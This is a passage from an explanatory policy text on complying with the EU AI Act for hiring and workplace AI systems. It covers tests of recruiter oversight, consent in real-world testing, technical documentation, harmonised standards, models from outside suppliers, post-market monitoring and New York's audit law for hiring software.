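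1. Two independent assessors rate a set of old or artificial applications, so that the tester knows which ones belong on the shortlist.
2. Each application carries a man's name for half of the recruiters and a woman's name for the other half.
3. The test software decides at random which applications each recruiter sees without advice, with the ranker's real advice, or with a planted error.
4. Recruiters work with the normal screens and at their normal pace. Afterwards the tester tells them about the errors.

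The applications without advice show what recruiters would do alone. Random assignment is necessary because the ranker's real mistakes probably occur in difficult applications, which recruiters might also misjudge without advice. The planted errors should resemble faults the provider has found or fears, such as a page missing from a scanned CV. Some recruiters should also receive advice that is slightly biased against one group throughout, to test whether anyone notices.

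The tester measures how many errors recruiters correct, how often they override good advice, and how long they take, all separately for women and men. Suppose they correct 60% of the wrong recommendations but also overturn 5% of the right ones. If the ranker is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, they correct 120 of its 200 errors and introduce 490 new ones. Review improves accuracy only if the ranker's error rate, e, satisfies:

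0.60 × e > 0.05 × (1 − e)

This means an error rate above about 7.7%. If the ranker made fewer errors than that, sending recruiters only the uncertain cases would be better than having them recheck everything.

Time per case is hard to interpret on its own. If recruiters spend 90 seconds on an application without the system's advice and 30 seconds on one with it, they may be saving time sensibly or barely reading. The tester can find out by checking whether recruiters miss more of the system's errors when they work faster.

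If recruiters correct 60% of the errors that harm men and 45% of those that harm women, the test needs about 170 errors of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-five recruiters could be enough if each reviews 100 applications, including five with planted errors that harm men and five with planted errors that harm women. The provider would need more recruiters if they differ widely in how they treat women and men. Because one in ten applications would contain a planted error, far more than in normal use, recruiters may become unusually alert, so the provider should treat the detection rate as optimistic.

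### When review improves accuracy but widens a gap

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 200 of each are qualified. The table shows the shortlist before and after recruiters review the ranker's choices.

| | Men, ranker alone | Men, after review | Women, ranker alone | Women, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people shortlisted | 140 | 180 | 130 | 140 |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
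| Total shortlisted | 170 | 195 | 160 | 155 |

The ranker alone makes the right decision for 81% of the 1,000 applicants. After review, accuracy rises to 89%, with improvements for both women and men. But the share of qualified people who reach the shortlist increases from 70% to 90% for men and only from 65% to 70% for women. The gap grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, and the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.79.

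Recruiters overrode the ranker to restore 40 of the 60 qualified men it had left out, but only 10 of the 70 qualified women. A provider that reported only the gain in accuracy would present this as a success and omit the difference between men and women.

The gap may come from the recruiters' preferences or from the design of the screen. If the screen lists rejected applicants by score, and the overlooked women have lower scores than the overlooked men, recruiters with limited time will reach the men first. The provider could test a version that hides names and shows rejected applicants in random order. If the gap remains, the recruiters may be reacting to something else in the CVs, such as part-time work. The employer is responsible for its recruiters' decisions, but the provider now knows that its intended safeguard can increase inequality, and Article 9 requires it to deal with that risk.

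### What laboratory tests miss

A recruiter taking part in a test has no manager waiting for a shortlist and will never work with the people on it. In interviews for the European study, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, a conflict that barely arises in an online task.

A test that starts with a finished score also misses the ways AI can influence a decision before there is a score. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals about generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they used AI to define job requirements, write interview criteria and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a faulty AI summary has no AI decision to override, because the rejection looks like their own. A provider whose tool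 does these things should plant errors in the summaries and criteria it uses for testing, as well as in the scores.

Some interviewees also described pressure from management to use AI, and a loss of skill that was worst among junior recruiters. The sample is small and included only people who used generative AI and agreed to talk about it, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Still, a two-hour test could not reveal a gradual loss of skill, so the provider would have to retest the same recruiters after several months of real use.

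### Testing in real workplaces

Article 60, with its six-month limit, also applies when a provider tests the ranker with real applicants and recruiters before the first sale. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register a workplace test in the EU database. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* reproduces the amended text.

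Further conditions in the European Union's original text still apply. The provider and the employer must agree in writing who is responsible for what, and qualified people from both must oversee the test. Participants can withdraw their consent at any time without giving a reason. The provider is liable for damage under the ordinary liability rules. It must report any serious incident and either take immediate measures or suspend the test until it has done so.

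Supervisors must also be able to disregard and reverse the system's output effectively. An employer can restore a rejected applicant before the interviews, but hardly after someone else has started the job. In the safest test, recruiters make their decisions before seeing the ranker's advice, then record what they would change without making those changes. This shows how much the advice sways them, but not how they would work if they saw it first. When software sets the pace of work, a supervisor can cancel the next target but cannot undo an injury, so limits on pace must be in place from the first day.

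According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the amended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that classify workplace systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far Article 60 binds providers of those systems now. Read strictly, Article 60 would require a provider to get approval before piloting a ranker that it could already sell without any assessment under the Act.

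A provider can also use a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment for developing and testing a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The plan can include real-world tests. Each EU country has until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others. The provider gets early advice from the regulator, which is useful while the standards are unfinished, but less help with data. Article 59 lets providers reuse personal data collected for other purposes only if the system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health or public services. A private company's hiring software would not normally qualify.

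The new Article 60a lets countries authorise real-world tests of machinery and the other products in Section B of Annex I. A country that uses this option must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission before applying it. Most of the conditions in Article 60 carry over, including consent and the time limit, but the one on reversing the system's output does not. This may be because a moving machine's actions are often irreversible, but it makes physical safeguards more important. Article 60a does not change the rules for software that ranks CVs or allocates tasks.

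### Whether an employee can refuse

Article 61 requires consent to be freely given (Future of Life Institute, *Article 61*). Participants must be told the purpose, conditions and length of the test, how to have the system's decisions reversed, and that they can refuse or withdraw without disadvantage. In a test of the CV ranker, the applicants are clearly participants. The recruiters probably are too, since the test records how quickly and how well they work.

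In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, but accepts exceptions where refusal has no adverse consequences. For example, when a film crew works in an office, anyone who does not want to appear on camera can be given an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. An employer that cannot rely on consent can often find another legal basis under the GDPR, but Article 60 of the AI Act offers no alternative to consent outside law enforcement. If workers cannot refuse freely, the test cannot lawfully go ahead.

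The outside researcher who asks recruiters for their consent could also pay those who take part and not tell the employer who refused, which seems workable. Refusals are easiest to keep confidential when recruiters test the system on old applications in a separate session, because in a live test everyone on a small team can see who is using the new screen. Job applicants need an equally good way to apply that doesn't use the ranker, and they need to believe that it is equally good.

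Pickers are the hardest case because, if the software assigns every task in the warehouse, a worker who refuses to take part still has to work around its decisions. The provider would have to keep the old system running alongside the new one for those who refuse, perhaps in a separate area, with the same pay and hours. If the employer cannot offer that, the provider should test with paid volunteers in a mock warehouse. A works council can negotiate these terms, but under Article 61 it cannot consent on behalf of individual workers.

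Voluntary participation also affects the results. If only 20 of 50 recruiters agree, they may be the most confident with software or the most careful in their work. The provider can compare their experience and usual workload with those of the whole team, using anonymous totals from the employer. It can also ask those who refuse why, and let them answer anonymously, because a fear of being monitored is a finding about the system.

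## How the assessment is documented, checked and updated

The provider of the CV ranker must collect its evidence, including the results of the tests with recruiters, in a technical file before the system goes on sale. Article 11 requires this file to demonstrate that the system meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The provider must keep the file up to date and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Authorities can demand the file, but employers, applicants and the public have no general right to read it, so they depend on shorter documents the provider writes for them.

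### The technical file and the instructions

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file. The table shows what the main items could mean for the ranker.

| Annex IV asks for | In the CV ranker's file |
|---|---|
| The main design choices and assumptions | Why the provider treats an interview invitation as a sign of suitability |
| The origin, labelling and cleaning of the data | The German applications from 2019 to 2024 and the assessors' ratings |
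| Test methods, metrics and reports | The parser's error rate, the matched applications and the comparison of women and men |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Results for older applicants, and a note on groups too small to test |
| Foreseeable sources of risk and discrimination | The penalty for career gaps |
| The risk management system | Why the provider accepted the remaining parsing errors |
| Changes and monitoring | Every new version, and the plan for checking results in use |

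Annex IV requires all test reports, dated and signed. The file should therefore include reports of the original parser's failed tests as well as the later test that met the threshold. An authority could then see how many attempts the provider needed and whether it changed the threshold between them.

The European Union's 2026 amendment lets small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies describe these items more simply, on a form that the European Commission must draw up. This saves a start-up a lot of work. But a company with ten staff can sell a tool that ranks job applicants to hundreds of employers, and the possible harm depends on how many people apply through it.

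Article 13 requires the instructions for use, which employers receive, to state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may create risks and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups. A hiring system's provider would find it hard to justify withholding an awkward result as not "appropriate" to publish, unless the group is so small that the figures would mislead readers or identify someone.

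Instructions are useful to an employer when they give specific test results, rather than a sentence such as "we regularly test our system for bias". They would include, for example, that in a test on 1,000 applications the ranker shortlisted 15% of the women and 20% of the men overall, but shortlisted both at the same rate within each of the two jobs. They would also include the test's limits: all the CVs were in German, and there were too few applicants with foreign diplomas to draw conclusions about them. A hotel in Lisbon could then see that nobody had tested the ranker on applicants like its own.

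### Self-assessment, declaration and registration

Most providers of workplace systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file. No outside body takes part, and among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require one.

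The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the system, and adds the CE marking. On a system that ranks CVs, the marking means only that the provider itself has declared the system compliant, though buyers may mistake it for outside certification.

The provider also registers the ranker in the EU database, where anyone can look it up. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions. A trade union or a journalist could compare what competing providers disclose about group results. Private employers do not have to register their use of the system, so applicants cannot find out from the database who uses it and have to rely on the employer, which is required to tell them.

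The rules on conformity assessment and registration have formally applied since August 2026, but they have no effect on workplace systems until December 2027, when those systems start to count as high-risk.

The practical arguments for self-assessment are that the provider knows the system best, few outside bodies have experience with AI, and a certificate for software that changes every month would soon be out of date. However, the provider profits from a favourable result, and Annex VI does not require the provider to involve anyone outside the development team. A careful provider could give the assessment to staff whose pay does not depend on sales, or hire an auditor.

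### What a harmonised standard can show

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard so far for high-risk systems. According to ETUC, the draft failed to get enough votes from national members in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC adopted a revised version on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

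The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and bias (prEN 18283) are still drafts. The Commission cited EN 18286 about eight and a half months after its comment period ended. The German comment period for the risk management standard ended in November, so at the same pace the Commission would cite it in late July 2027, only about four months before the duties begin.

A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which authorities must accept unless they have evidence to the contrary. They will probably accept it for EN 18286, which concerns Article 17. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, and only as far as the standard covers them. Read literally, that excludes EN 18286. But the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the section that contains Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN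 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a way to demonstrate conformity with that article.

Following EN 18286 is not evidence that a system that ranks job applicants treats them fairly, because a company can have an exemplary procedure for approving tests and still approve a system that overlooks suitable women. Harmonised standards also do not bind a court deciding whether an employer discriminated.

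Some scholars doubt that standards bodies should deal with such questions at all. In *Standardised bias*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue that the Act leaves difficult choices about bias to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies can make the choices themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. The resulting standards could be too vague to help providers or too rigid for the many different uses of AI.

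Davis and Schmidt also give the main reasons for relying on standards. Legislators cannot write detailed tests for a technology that changes quickly, while standards bodies can draw on specialists and give providers more certainty. In January 2025 the Commission tried to meet the objection by proposing to tell the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights and to avoid copying international standards that might conflict with the Act.

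Adding experts improves the discussion but does not give a committee the authority to decide how much inequality is tolerable. Standards could sensibly specify how to measure an error rate, how many people to test and how to report uncertainty, while the law sets the acceptable gap between women and men. The draft on risk management partly follows this division, since it sets no acceptable levels. But that leaves the choice to the provider, which has even less legitimacy than the committee. Authorities and courts can correct the provider's choice only afterwards.

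### Systems built on another company's model

A provider that builds on another company's language model has to document a system it can only partly inspect. Punzi and colleagues studied this problem with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their recruitment system, the typical product described earlier, uses such a model without further training. If the model both reads the CV and scores how well it matches the job, the provider cannot tell from a low score whether the model misread the CV or misjudged the match.

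Their toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. In a worked example, they apply a few of these questions to the matching score. One question is which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict job performance. The provider can answer with its written instructions to the model and an ablation test, which removes one feature at a time and measures how the score changes. If removing the name of a famous university lowers an applicant's score by 8 points out of 100, and removing two years of relevant experience lowers it by 3, the provider would have to explain why the university affects the score more.

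Another question is which patterns in the results the provider treats as signs of risk. The evidence could be logs of past scores and an automatic alert when the gap between groups exceeds a limit. A third question is what could go wrong if the supplier's model fails or changes, which the provider could answer with records of model versions and a fallback procedure.

These questions are much more concrete than the Act, but answering all 488 would not prove a system is fair. Some cover only whether a procedure exists, and the toolkit has no pass marks. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, and they want to involve affected people and civil society organisations in later work. One question still refers to Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment replaced with Article 4a.

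Some answers are available only from the model's supplier. Annex XI requires the supplier to document its training methods, its main design choices and how it looked for bias in its data, but the supplier is obliged to give this information only to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and to national authorities. Companies that build on the model receive the shorter list of information in Annex XII, which includes a general description of the model and the origin of its data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model suppliers largely keeps this division, and suppliers can also invoke trade secrets. As a result, the ranker's provider may never learn whether the supplier tested the model for bias against older people, even though the provider is responsible for the finished system.

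Without access to the model's internals, the provider can still learn a great deal from matched applications, ablation tests, repeated runs, comparisons between groups and trials with recruiters. These tests are good at revealing bias, but they provide little evidence of what causes it. The provider also cannot rule out faults in how the model handles kinds of CV that it never tried.

Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The provider could ask for:

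- a fixed version of the model;
- notice before any change;
- a period in which the old and new versions are both available;
- the supplier's own test results on hiring.

A small software company may lack the bargaining power to get all this. The AI Office is supposed to help by recommending voluntary contract terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not published any yet.

Different rules apply to a personnel department that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment system. Where the chatbot's provider has to cooperate, the amended Article 25(2) requires it to provide sufficient documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

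### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the supplier replaces the model one night without telling anyone. The next morning, the ranker's technical file is out of date.

The provider can detect such changes by scoring the same 1,000 applications every week. If random variation normally changes 2% of the decisions, the provider should expect about 20 changes and will rarely see more than 33. If 60 decisions change, something other than chance is almost certainly responsible. This may not show in the total number of shortlisted applicants, which stays the same if 30 people gain a place and 30 lose one.

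This check does not show whether the new model is better or worse. The provider has to work out which of its earlier results are still valid.

| Earlier evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Assessors' ratings of the test applications | Still valid, because the assessors did not use the model |
| Parsing error rate | Still valid only if the parser works without the model |
| Matched applications | Repeat the test |
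| Selection and error rates by group | Calculate them again on the same applications |
| Trial with recruiters | Repeat it if the scores, explanations or typical errors have changed noticeably |

If the change is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. The Act's definition does not specify who makes the change, so a supplier could apparently cause one without the provider's knowledge.

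The provider can prepare for this by describing in its file the changes it expects, the tests a new model must pass and what happens if it fails. A new model that passes would then probably not need a completely new assessment, though this is not certain because Article 43 explicitly exempts planned changes only in systems that continue to learn after sale.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

The provider's post-market monitoring plan under Article 72 is part of the technical file. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before providers need it.

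Employers hold much of the data, but a single employer may have too few applicants to notice a problem. Suppose the ranker normally shortlists 18% of women, and an update lowers this to 15% while the men's rate stays the same. The provider sets an alarm that goes off by chance in about 2% of months. With data on 800 women a month from many employers, the alarm has about a 60% chance of detecting the drop in the first month. An employer with 80 female applicants a month would have about an 8% chance. The provider's contracts should therefore provide for employers to send it monthly totals for women and men.

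The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a likely link between the incident and the system, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. If someone dies, the limit is ten days. If a forklift driver breaks a leg because the drowsiness alarm failed, the provider will probably recognise this as a serious incident.

Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, and these are much harder to recognise. A selection-rate ratio of 0.75 may be discrimination, or it may have a lawful explanation that only the employer knows. Waiting for a court to decide would delay the provider's report by years, but reporting every gap would send the authority many harmless cases. The provider could reasonably report a gap once it finds that the gap persists within each job and knows of no plausible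 justification. The time limit may be shorter for a ranker sold in several countries, because the Act allows only two days to report a "widespread infringement".

The time limits start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, which also creates an incentive to monitor carelessly and so become aware of fewer incidents. Article 72 is meant to prevent this, but authorities can enforce it only if they check what the provider monitors.

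### Authorities and equality bodies

National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and the data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. They can also act against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The AI Office takes over this role if the same company or corporate group developed both the ranker and the general-purpose model behind it. Two competing rankers could therefore have different supervisors just because only one of the companies built its own model. The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, such as LinkedIn, and receives the incident reports for all of these systems.

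The 2026 amendment also changed Article 77 so that equality bodies request information from the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the provider if necessary and must pass them on without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the provider directly. They also have a right to ask for further testing, which matters because even a long file may have no results for disabled applicants.

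### What happened in New York

New York City has already tried to make employers document bias in hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required them to have an independent auditor examine the software every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains that the audit must compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. It compares selection rates if the software selects applicants, or the share of each group scoring above the median if the software scores them. The law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' rates.

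It also applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If two employers use the same ranker differently, only one of them might need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, so the missing documents do not show that they broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count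 the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to.

Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since it could help an applicant sue.

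Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found weaknesses in the method as well, including missing demographic data. Suppose a tool selects 20% of 400 men and 18% of 400 women, a ratio of 0.90, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If these were 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 28 of the men and 10 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.76.

The comparison with the median can also mislead. In the earlier example of a ranking with 400 women and 600 men, 190 women and 310 men might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92. But only two women were among the first 20 applicants, so the ratio is 0.17 for a recruiter who reads no further.

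Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to find out why it received so few.

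New York's law requires an independent auditor, so its experience is not a direct test of self-assessment. The EU's rules for workplace systems are weaker in that respect. But New York let companies decide whether the law applied to them, which made violations almost impossible to count. The EU faces a smaller version of this problem. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must register the system, so outsiders can at least see the claim, although the 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry. A provider that simply decides its product is not on the list of high-risk uses leaves no record of that decision for outsiders to see.

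The New York law's other weaknesses apply less to the AI Act. The Act places the main duties on the provider, which can examine and change the system, whereas most New York employers rent their tools. It also requires providers to reduce the risks they find, and whether a system is high-risk does not depend on how much weight an employer gives its score. The Act's fines are far higher than New York's maximum of $1,500 per violation per day.

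Rejected job applicants rarely know enough to complain, and officials without technical help will miss faults in a provider's file. An EU authority could instead keep its own confidential set of matched CVs, run them through every registered CV-ranking system, and compare the results with the figures in each provider's instructions.
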